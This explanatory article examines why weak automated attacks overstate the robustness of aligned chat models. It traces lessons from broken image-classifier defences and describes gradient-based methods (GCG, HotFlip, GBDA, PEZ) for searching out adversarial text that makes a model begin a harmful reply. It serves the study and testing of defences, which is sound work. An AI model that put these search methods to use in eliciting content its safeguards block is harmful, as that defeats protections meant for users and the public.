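# Weak text attacks and the overstated robustness of aligned language models

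## What does it mean when an attack on a language model fails?

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Companies that offer language models as chat assistants train them further to answer questions helpfully and refuse requests that could cause harm, and researchers call the resulting models aligned. An attack on an aligned model is a search for an input that makes it produce output this extra training should prevent. The automated searches that researchers ran against chat models in early 2023 mostly failed. When a search fails, either the model is robust, meaning that no such input exists within the rules of the test, or the search was too weak to find one.

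### From tokens to a reply

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. The software can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or always pick the most probable one, in which case the same input gives the same reply.

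Chat assistants also work by continuing a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a software library that runs language models, states that all such models do this, "whether chat-trained or not". Developers first train a base model on a huge corpus of text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) write in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that base models do not reliably follow instructions, probably because internet text contains few pairs of instructions and answers, and that they reproduce the bias and profanity in their training text. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which continues the training on tasks phrased as instructions, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model towards replies that human annotators prefer.

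Both methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute next-token probabilities, so that it becomes much more likely to refuse a harmful request and much less likely to comply. The model can still produce the unwanted reply, because every token keeps some probability, however small. A different input could in principle make that reply more likely again, and the model is robust to attack if no permitted input does so.

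### What the attacker controls

A person who types into a chat assistant supplies only part of the text the model receives. A chat template wraps each message in a fixed pattern of special tokens that labels it with a role. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the usual roles as system, for the operator's instructions, user, for the person's messages, and assistant, for the model's replies. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes its reply from there.

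The attacker chooses a message *x* but does not control the text around it: the earlier conversation and markers before it, and the closing markers after it. Some earlier work on attacking language models let the attacker write the tokens directly before the model's output, which Carlini and colleagues point out makes an attack much easier. Letting the attacker do this is reasonable when studying a tool that completes a programmer's code. In a chat, however, the attacker's message is followed by a marker that the model has learned to follow with an assistant's answer, and the attacker has to influence the first word of the reply despite that marker.

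For a language model, an adversarial input is a message optimized to make the model produce output that its training should prevent. It need not make sense to a human reader, unlike the jailbreaks that people write by hand, in which a user might claim to be a researcher who needs examples of forbidden text. Image research usually also requires the altered picture to look almost the same as the original. For a chat message, the usual limit is on the number of tokens the attacker may add or change.

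Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower any quantity the model computes. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and observe outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box attackers into those who receive the model's scores for possible next tokens and those who receive only the finished text. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can mount a white-box attack on it.

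A search also needs a quantity to improve, and "a harmful reply" is an awkward one. Many different replies would count, and to score a complete reply the attacker would have to generate it token by token and then compute gradients back through every step. Most automated attacks instead pick a short target string, tokens t₁ to tₘ, with which the reply should begin. They then look for the message that minimizes the target-prefix loss:

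L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | a, x, b, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here *a* and *b* are the fixed text before and after the attacker's message *x*, and the sum runs over the tokens of the target. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin its reply with the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. Suppose a target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn. The target then has a probability of 0.00004 and a loss of about 10.1 (using natural logarithms). If a changed message raises only the first probability, to 0.6, the target's probability becomes 0.24 and the loss drops to about 1.4.

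A prefix can stand in for a whole harmful reply because, as Carlini and colleagues found in their tests, a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue it without further pressure from the attacker. The prefix also takes little compute to evaluate, since its tokens are known in advance and one pass through the model scores them all. But it is an imperfect substitute, because a model can begin with the prefix and then refuse, or comply in quite different words.

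Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted targets for which the attack finds an adversarial input under a stated budget and grader. The budget limits things such as how many tokens the attacker may change and how many candidates the search may test. The grader is the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the rate usually counts goals reached, not individual attempts, so more attempts per goal can raise it. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its budget and grader.

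### What a failure is evidence of

A claim that a model is robust covers every input the rules allow. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine learning defences. The defender cannot try every input, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a prominent 2023 attack that appends 20 optimized tokens to a request, makes 512 queries to the model at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total.

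One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the input and read the reply in case the grader misjudged it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. The 2019 guide notes that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attack should do far better than random trials because it searches for failures deliberately, but how much better depends on the attack and can't be determined from the success rate alone.

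Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this into a definition. They studied image classifiers, and they distinguished the loss that a model suffers on the worst permitted input from the loss that it suffers on the input a particular attack happens to find. The second figure can never exceed the first. They named the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The same bookkeeping works for attack success rates on language models:

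measured rate = share of targets with an adversarial input − share of targets where one exists and the attack missed it

An experiment measures only how often an attack succeeds. That rate depends on how often an adversarial input exists and how often the attack finds one when it does, and both are unknown. A low success rate is apparent robustness, whether adversarial inputs are rare, the attack often misses them, or both. Uesato and colleagues suggested that the attack's ability to find adversarial inputs is easier to reason about, by asking whether the evaluation would detect them if the model had any. Known-solution tests check this directly by running the attack on cases where an adversarial input is already known to exist.

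A hypothetical example shows how much a weak attack can overstate a model's robustness. A laboratory tests a chat model on 100 harmful requests. Attack A succeeds on 5 of them. Attack B, which has the same limit on message length but searches better, succeeds on 90 against the same model. If the laboratory had run only A, it could have published an attack success rate of 5% and described the model as 95% robust. B's result shows that adversarial inputs existed for at least 90 of the requests, so at least 85 of A's 95 failures occurred because A missed an input that would have worked. At most 10 requests remain undecided, and a third attack might succeed on those too.

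If a second model has adversarial inputs for exactly 5 of the 100 requests, and attack A finds all five, A again scores 5%. Its score therefore cannot distinguish this model from the first, for which adversarial inputs exist for nearly every request.

Something close to the first half of this example has happened with a real model. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model, behind a filter that screens out unnatural-looking text. They ran several versions of one attack on the same 50 harmful requests, three times each. The average success rate was 8% when the search optimized against the model alone and 88% when it optimized against the model and filter together. Starting every search from the same initial string, instead of reusing what had worked on the previous request, lowered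 the 88% to 36%. Allowing up to 500 search steps instead of 100 raised the 88% to 99.3%. A reader who saw only the 8% figure would have thought the filter gave protection that it did not.

Chen and colleagues describe a failed attack as giving an upper bound on worst-case robustness, meaning the model is at most as robust as the attack suggests and perhaps much less. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no input within some distance of the original can change the outcome. Such proofs exist for some systems, but so far they cover only small changes. For one harmful-content detector built on GPT-4o and protected by random changes to its input tokens, the guarantee covers about two substituted tokens on average.

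### Two reasons for attacking a model

How much a failure matters depends on the purpose of the attack. Carlini and colleagues (2023) separate two purposes. The first is to learn what a real adversary could achieve. That adversary may be a user who wants instructions the developer has forbidden, or an outsider who plants text in an email that somebody's AI assistant will read (prompt injection). A test of this should copy the adversary's access and resources. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. A failure in a realistic test is some evidence that this kind of attacker, with this budget, would have little success against these targets, at least until someone publishes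 a better method.

The second purpose is to measure worst-case behaviour, whether or not anyone is likely to attack. Engineers may want to know how a self-driving car handles the most misleading road scene possible even if they expect no one to stage it. The 2023 experiments mainly served this purpose. Their aim was to find any valid input that reached the goal, and whether a person would plausibly use it was secondary. The tester should therefore have every advantage, including white-box access and a great deal of computing power. Nasr and colleagues assume a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they do not consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

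When a weak or poorly informed attacker fails to break a model, that does not show how the model would hold up in the worst case. Conversely, Chen and colleagues caution that a defence that collapses under white-box attack may still be useful against people who have less information. The automated attacks of early 2023 had full access to the weights of the models they targeted, so their failure cannot be explained by a lack of information about the model, only by the models' robustness, the quality of the search, or both.

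## What did a decade of broken image defences teach about measuring robustness?

Researchers who study image classifiers faced the problem of weak attacks long before anyone attacked a chat model. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as truck or airplane. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make such a network choose the wrong class. Defenders then published networks that seemed to resist these changes, but when other researchers used better attacks, most of the apparent resistance disappeared. Both groups reported robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack has altered them. A weak attack makes this figure too high, just as it makes an attack success rate on a language model too low.

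### Projected gradient descent

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in most of these tests, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may usually change all of these numbers, but none by more than a perturbation limit ε of 8. Researchers often write the limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. The permitted images form a small box around the original.

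Inside this box the attacker looks for an image with a high loss L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The attacker of a chat model lowers the loss of a reply they want, whereas here the attacker raises the loss of the right answer. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It repeats one update:

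x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)))

The attack starts from a random point in the box. It runs the network forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient ∇L, which has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers. A positive entry means that raising that number would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any number outside the box back to the nearest permitted value. For example, a colour value of 100 in the original image may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103, the step is 2 and the gradient entry stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

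Mądry and colleagues used 20 such steps in their hardest CIFAR-10 test, which requires 20 forward and backward passes per image. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues took several images and started the attack from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. This suggests that other attacks using only gradients would do little better on those networks. An image with a higher loss could still exist, and the experiment gives no evidence about networks whose gradients are useless.

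### Defensive distillation and the missing gradient

Defensive distillation was one such case. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same size to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. In both rounds, the defender divides the network's class scores, called logits, by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. When the finished network is in use, T goes back to 1. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also stopped FGSM.

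That report is dated 19 July 2016. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified a standard attack and forced a label of their choice on 96.4% of test images of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded on every image tested.

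They also worked out why the earlier attacks had failed. A network that trains with T = 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, to make up for the division. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With T back at 1, these huge logits give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that a computer's 32-bit arithmetic often rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is

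∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If p_y rounds to 1 and every other p_i rounds to 0, the whole expression is zero and the attack has no direction to move in. The adversarial images are still there. Dividing the logits by T again repaired one of the old attacks, and since this shrinks all logits equally, it doesn't change which class comes out on top. FGSM still failed after the same repair, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

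Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. A toy example adapted from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this. The "image" is a single number x, and the classifier computes the score z(x) = 10 × (0.525 − x). It answers "cat" if the score is zero or more and "dog" otherwise. The original image, x = 0.50, scores 0.25, so the answer is "cat". The attacker may move x by up to 0.03. At x = 0.53 the score is −0.05 and the answer is "dog". The gradient of the score is −10 everywhere, so PGD moves x straight to 0.53.

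Suppose the defender rounds the score down to a multiple of 0.1. Every x keeps its label, so the classifier is no more robust. But the rounded score is flat between jumps, so its gradient there is zero and PGD stays wherever it starts. It succeeds only if its random starting point already lies between 0.525 and 0.53, which happens about one time in twelve. An attacker who ignores the gradient can compare the rounded scores at x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, see that the score falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and conclude that x should increase.

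### Attacks designed for the defence

After attacks broke distillation, many defenders tried to detect adversarial images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers and evaded all of them. One method retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial images, using examples made in advance by attacking the original network. The retrained network caught 98.5% of new images that the same attack made against the original. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

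Attacks can also fail because of a poor choice of loss. Another detector switched off parts of the network at random and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner included this variation in their loss, but the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They traced the failure to the loss, whose values differed so widely in size that gradient descent worked badly on it, and changed the objective. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness, even though they had designed the attack for it and had full access to the network.

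Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for a kind of gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

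Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, like the staircase above. One, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by running the real defence forward and using a smooth approximation of it only to compute the gradient. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but they measured 30%.

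Other defences made random changes, so the gradient from one run pointed the wrong way in the next. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the accuracy to 0%. The remaining defences passed the image through so many rounds of computation that gradients shrank towards zero or grew without limit. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by using approximations or searching over a different set of variables.

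Athalye and colleagues derived five warning signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative attack, which ought to be stronger.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on how far it may change the image still fails on some images. Any classifier should fall to such an attack, since the attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square.
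- Random sampling of 100,000 or more permitted images finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

Each sign is a result that could not occur if the gradient attack were working properly. One had already appeared in the evaluation of thermometer encoding, where adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not catch every case. Zimmermann and colleagues later proposed a test for weak attacks on image defences, which checks whether an attack can find an adversarial image that is known to exist.

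By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, without needing new technical tools. They thought the defenders had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering what their own defence required. They sent their results to the defenders, and all but one team agreed that the attacks worked; the remaining team never replied.

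One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could alter which values survived and make the loss jump, so the gradient was accurate only within a very small distance of the image. The designers disrupted the gradient deliberately, and claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

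### A standard test

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. Even researchers who tried to follow the existing testing guidelines got it wrong, because they had to tune the attack by hand for every new defence. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

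Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss. The other uses a loss that divides the gap between the logits of the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the gradient does not vanish when logits are inflated, as they are in defensive distillation. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients.

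One network, whose designers had claimed 31.4% robust accuracy, shows the value of combining these attacks. Its accuracy was 89.48% under the PGD version with the usual loss and 0% under the version with the ratio. Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. In the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation.

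Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, and the k-winners-take-all defence shows why it should not be the final one. They measured 18.5% robust accuracy for a network from the k-winners-take-all paper, which had claimed 52.4%. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack left it at 32.34%, another case of the second warning sign. The averaging attack reduced accuracy to almost zero. The two teams probably tested different networks, since the claimed figures differ slightly, but the gap between their results fits Tramèr and colleagues' argument that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

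### Why adversarial training held up

One defence survived every one of these re-tests with only small losses. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network while training it and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and δ for a permitted change to the image. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the worst change for the current weights, and the outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that change. If the attack finds the worst change and the loss there is low, no permitted change can fool the network.

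On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. They released the code and invited others to break the network. Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below the claimed figure, and noted that the original evaluation had checked for all five warning signs. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% accuracy under attack for a version reported at 47.04%.

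The extra-class detector of 2017 had also trained on adversarial images, but on a fixed set made against an earlier network. It learned to recognize that set, and an attacker who optimized against the new network found adversarial images outside it. When the attack runs inside the training loop, it targets the current weights each time, so a weakness that appears in one round of training produces adversarial images for the next.

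Generating fresh attacks during training isn't enough if the attacks are weak. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks with one-step FGSM at the larger perturbation limits, and these had no robustness against PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of images that the network could learn to handle only those. Thermometer encoding failed in a similar way. Its training used an iterative attack, but that attack worked poorly on the encoded images. The resulting accuracy under attack was 30%, lower than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues recorded for adversarial training without the encoding. A weak attack therefore yields a less robust network when used in training and overstates that network's robustness when used in testing.

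A result of 45.8% is still far from robust, and the gain in robustness lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which was 95.2% with normal training. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change not used in training. Defences with mathematical guarantees have so far usually covered only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

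### Breaks since 2024

Researchers kept repeating the old mistakes. A prominent recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines predictions from several layers of a network, each applied to noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its reported robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that adaptive attacks reduced these to 11% and 14%. Two existing tests for gradient masking would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable. One plots the loss around an image to check whether it is smooth enough for an attack to follow.

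*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that kept 80% to 90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack when a differentiable component was placed in front of them, although the researchers could break them completely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that read marks on ballots and found that some had gradients of exactly zero. Nobody had designed these networks to resist attack. Ordinary training had made them so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero, much as it had in defensive distillation nine years earlier. A modified version of Croce and Hein's ratio loss recovered the gradient.

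Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. One older compression model failed under adaptive attack, but two models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using the true gradients of these two models were usually the strongest or close to it, as expected when gradients are not masked. These results are recent, though, and several earlier defences also looked sound until another team attacked them.

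### What image researchers could rely on

Finding these errors took years, even though image researchers had PGD, a strong attack that needs only a few dozen passes through the network, so they could run it on every training image as well as every test image. PGD works because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, so the gradient predicts fairly well what the next small step will do.

Image researchers also agreed on how much an attacker may change an image. Almost everyone who tested on CIFAR-10 used the same limit of about 8/255 per pixel, so Croce and Hein could compare dozens of defences from different papers in one table, and defenders could not dismiss a bad result by saying the attack had changed the image too much. The RobustBench benchmark now ranks image defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

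Early in 2023, people testing chat models could not make the small changes used in image attacks, because a message is made of whole tokens and no token can change by a small fraction. They also had no agreed limit like the 8/255 used for images. One tester might let the attacker add twenty tokens, while another let them rewrite the entire message. When an attack succeeded against only a few requests, testers had no equivalent of PGD to compare it with, and re-tests of language-model defences came later.

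## Why is it harder to search for adversarial text than for adversarial images?

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, by looking the token up in a table with one list for every item in its vocabulary. Everything after the lookup is smooth, so a slightly different embedding would give slightly different next-token probabilities. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore compute the gradient of the target-prefix loss for every number in every embedding, just as an image attacker does for pixels.

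An image attacker can follow that gradient in small steps, because raising a colour value from 103 to 105 still gives a valid image. A text attacker who changes an embedding by a similarly small amount gets a list of numbers that matches no token, so nobody can type it into a chat window. Text attackers can only swap one token for another, moving from one row of the table to another.

Suppose the attacker controls 20 positions and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. There are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to change a single token. Testing each one takes a run of the model, and testing them all takes two and a half times as many runs as GCG's entire search. Some tokens may help only in combination, and there are about 195 billion ways to change two positions at once. If all 20 positions can change, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences.

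These numbers alone don't explain the difficulty, because an image attacker faces much larger ones. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 in either direction, it has 17 possible values, and there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images. PGD still needs only a few dozen steps, because the gradient can be used to predict the effect of changing all 3,072 values at once, and the prediction is accurate for steps of one or two units. Text attackers needed a prediction that would stay accurate for the larger change of replacing one token with another.

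### Estimating the effect of a swap

Most of them used the gradient anyway. If a token with embedding e_old gives way to one with embedding e_new, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line through the current point, gives

L(e_new) ≈ L(e_old) + (e_new − e_old) · g

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at e_old, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived the estimate in a slightly different form, writing each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the alphabet. Swapping character a for character b then subtracts 1 at a's place and adds 1 at b's, so the estimated change is the gradient entry for b minus the gradient entry for a. The two forms agree because the gradient entry for b is the dot product of b's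 embedding and g.

The estimate takes very little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the model give g at every position, and scoring each of the 640,000 swaps then takes one multiplication of two lists. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) found that scoring the whole vocabulary for a position this way took less computation than a single forward pass in all the models it attacked.

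The gradient estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token sits at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is 2(e − 1) = −2. The vocabulary has two other tokens, at 0.9 and at 5. The estimated change in loss is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 for the token at 0.9 and 5 × (−2) = −10 for the token at 5, so an attack that relies on the estimate picks 5. The true loss at 5 is 16, against 0.01 at 0.9. The gradient correctly shows that e should increase, but not where the loss stops falling. The estimate is accurate over short distances. For a move from 0 to 0.1, the estimated drop in loss is 0.2 and the true drop is 0.19.

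The estimate also grows in proportion to distance. When two tokens lie in the same favourable direction, the farther one always gets the better score, even though its estimate is usually less reliable.

### Shortlists of promising swaps

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip to fool a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. The attack applies a promising change, then recomputes the gradient on the altered text to find the next one. A beam search keeps the ten best partial sets of changes. For a beam of width b and r changes, this takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. Testing every change exactly would multiply that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. HotFlip scores a set by adding up the estimated effects of its changes, so the errors in the estimates add up as well.

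This was accurate enough on the news classifier, where the attack succeeded on more than 90% of stories even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. They also attacked a sentiment classifier that read whole words, allowing only replacements that were likely to preserve the meaning of the sentence. This attack produced 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. They attributed the low number to the strict constraints, so it reflects the rules of the test as well as the quality of the search.

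Wallace and colleagues looked for a universal trigger, a short string that would cause the same error when added to any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and used the linear estimate to pick the most promising tokens for each position. They then ran a left-to-right beam search, scoring each candidate by its actual loss on the batch. Computing the actual loss catches swaps like the one to 5 in the example, but it requires running the model for each candidate, so they kept the beams small and noted that larger ones might give better results. They also tried projected gradient descent on the embeddings, but the linear estimate converged faster.

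The triggers worked best on classifiers. In one test, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same search for a benign purpose, finding prompts that reveal what masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text, learned in training. It updates one position at a time. It ranks the vocabulary by the linear estimate, runs the model once with each of the top k tokens, and keeps the token with the best measured score. Each update therefore takes one forward and one backward pass plus k forward passes, with k between 10 and 100 in the experiments. In sentiment analysis of movie reviews, the model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt's prompts and 85.2% with a prompt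 that the researchers wrote by hand. The search, including the choice of settings, took two days on eight graphics processors.

With k = 2, AutoPrompt would solve the toy example, because it would measure the loss at both 0.9 and 5 and keep 0.9. But if the vocabulary had another hundred tokens beyond 5, they would fill a shortlist of 100 and the attack would never test 0.9. Measuring the exact loss lets the search reject bad swaps on the shortlist, but it can't recover good swaps that the estimate ranks too low to be included.

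### Relaxed tokens and rounding

Another group of methods lets the search leave the table of embeddings and returns to real tokens later. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replaced each token with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Their method, GBDA, stores a score Θᵢⱼ for every position i and every token j. Softmax turns the scores for a position into probabilities πᵢⱼ, and the model receives the weighted average of all the embeddings:

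e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j)

The scores can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. With 20 positions and 32,000 possible tokens at each, there are 640,000 scores, and one backward pass computes the gradient for all of them.

The attacker ultimately needs real tokens drawn from the distribution, but a random draw has no usable gradient. GBDA approximates the draw with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each score, divides by a temperature T and applies softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the result resembles a real draw, while a higher temperature gives a smoother blend. A run has 100 updates, each using ten such samples, and a complete attack took about 20 seconds per text.

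Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to change the label a classifier gives a text, with extra terms in the loss to keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original. On news stories, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used model, from 95.1% to 2.5%.

Optimizing over blends of tokens can fail when the blends are converted back to real tokens. For example, if the loss is again (e − 1)² and the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings 0 and 2, gradient descent can reach a loss of 0 with an equal blend of the two, which has embedding 1. Either real token has a loss of 1. The rounding error is the difference between the blend's loss and the loss of the tokens that replace it. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that some draws may fail even after the optimization has succeeded, so they drew up to 100 texts from the optimized distribution and stopped at the first one the classifier got wrong.

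A smaller error arises because a classifier usually receives text and splits it into tokens itself. GBDA might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", and the classifier might split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely spoiled an attack. They computed all their results after converting the tokens to text and back.

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) looked for a better time to round embeddings to tokens. One option is to optimize the embeddings freely, which produces a soft prompt, a series of embeddings that match no tokens, and round at the end. They cite earlier work in which rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest tokens badly degraded its performance. The other option is to round after every step, which is the closest text equivalent of PGD, since PGD also returns to the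 permitted set after each step. But rounding to a token can cancel the whole step, while an image projection trims only the part that goes too far.

In the example with tokens at 0, 0.9 and 5, suppose the attacker multiplies the gradient by a step size of 0.1. The first step moves e from 0 to 0.2, where the nearest token is still 0, so the search returns to 0 and stays there. A step size of 1 would move e to 2, which rounds to 0.9, and a step size of 2 would move it to 4, which rounds to 5. Wen and colleagues reported that earlier methods got stuck this way unless the step size was extensively tuned.

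Their own method, PEZ, keeps an unrounded copy P of the embeddings throughout the search. At each step it does the following:

- It finds the real tokens P′ nearest to P.
- It computes the gradient of the loss at P′.
- It applies that gradient to P.

With a step size of 0.1, the copy in the example moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.6 the nearest token is 0.9. Small steps now add up to a change of token. However, PEZ measures the gradient at the nearest token and applies it to the copy, which causes other errors. The gradient at 0.9 is still slightly negative, so the copy keeps moving up by 0.02 per step. After 118 more steps it passes the midpoint between 0.9 and 5, and a run that stopped then would return the token at 5.

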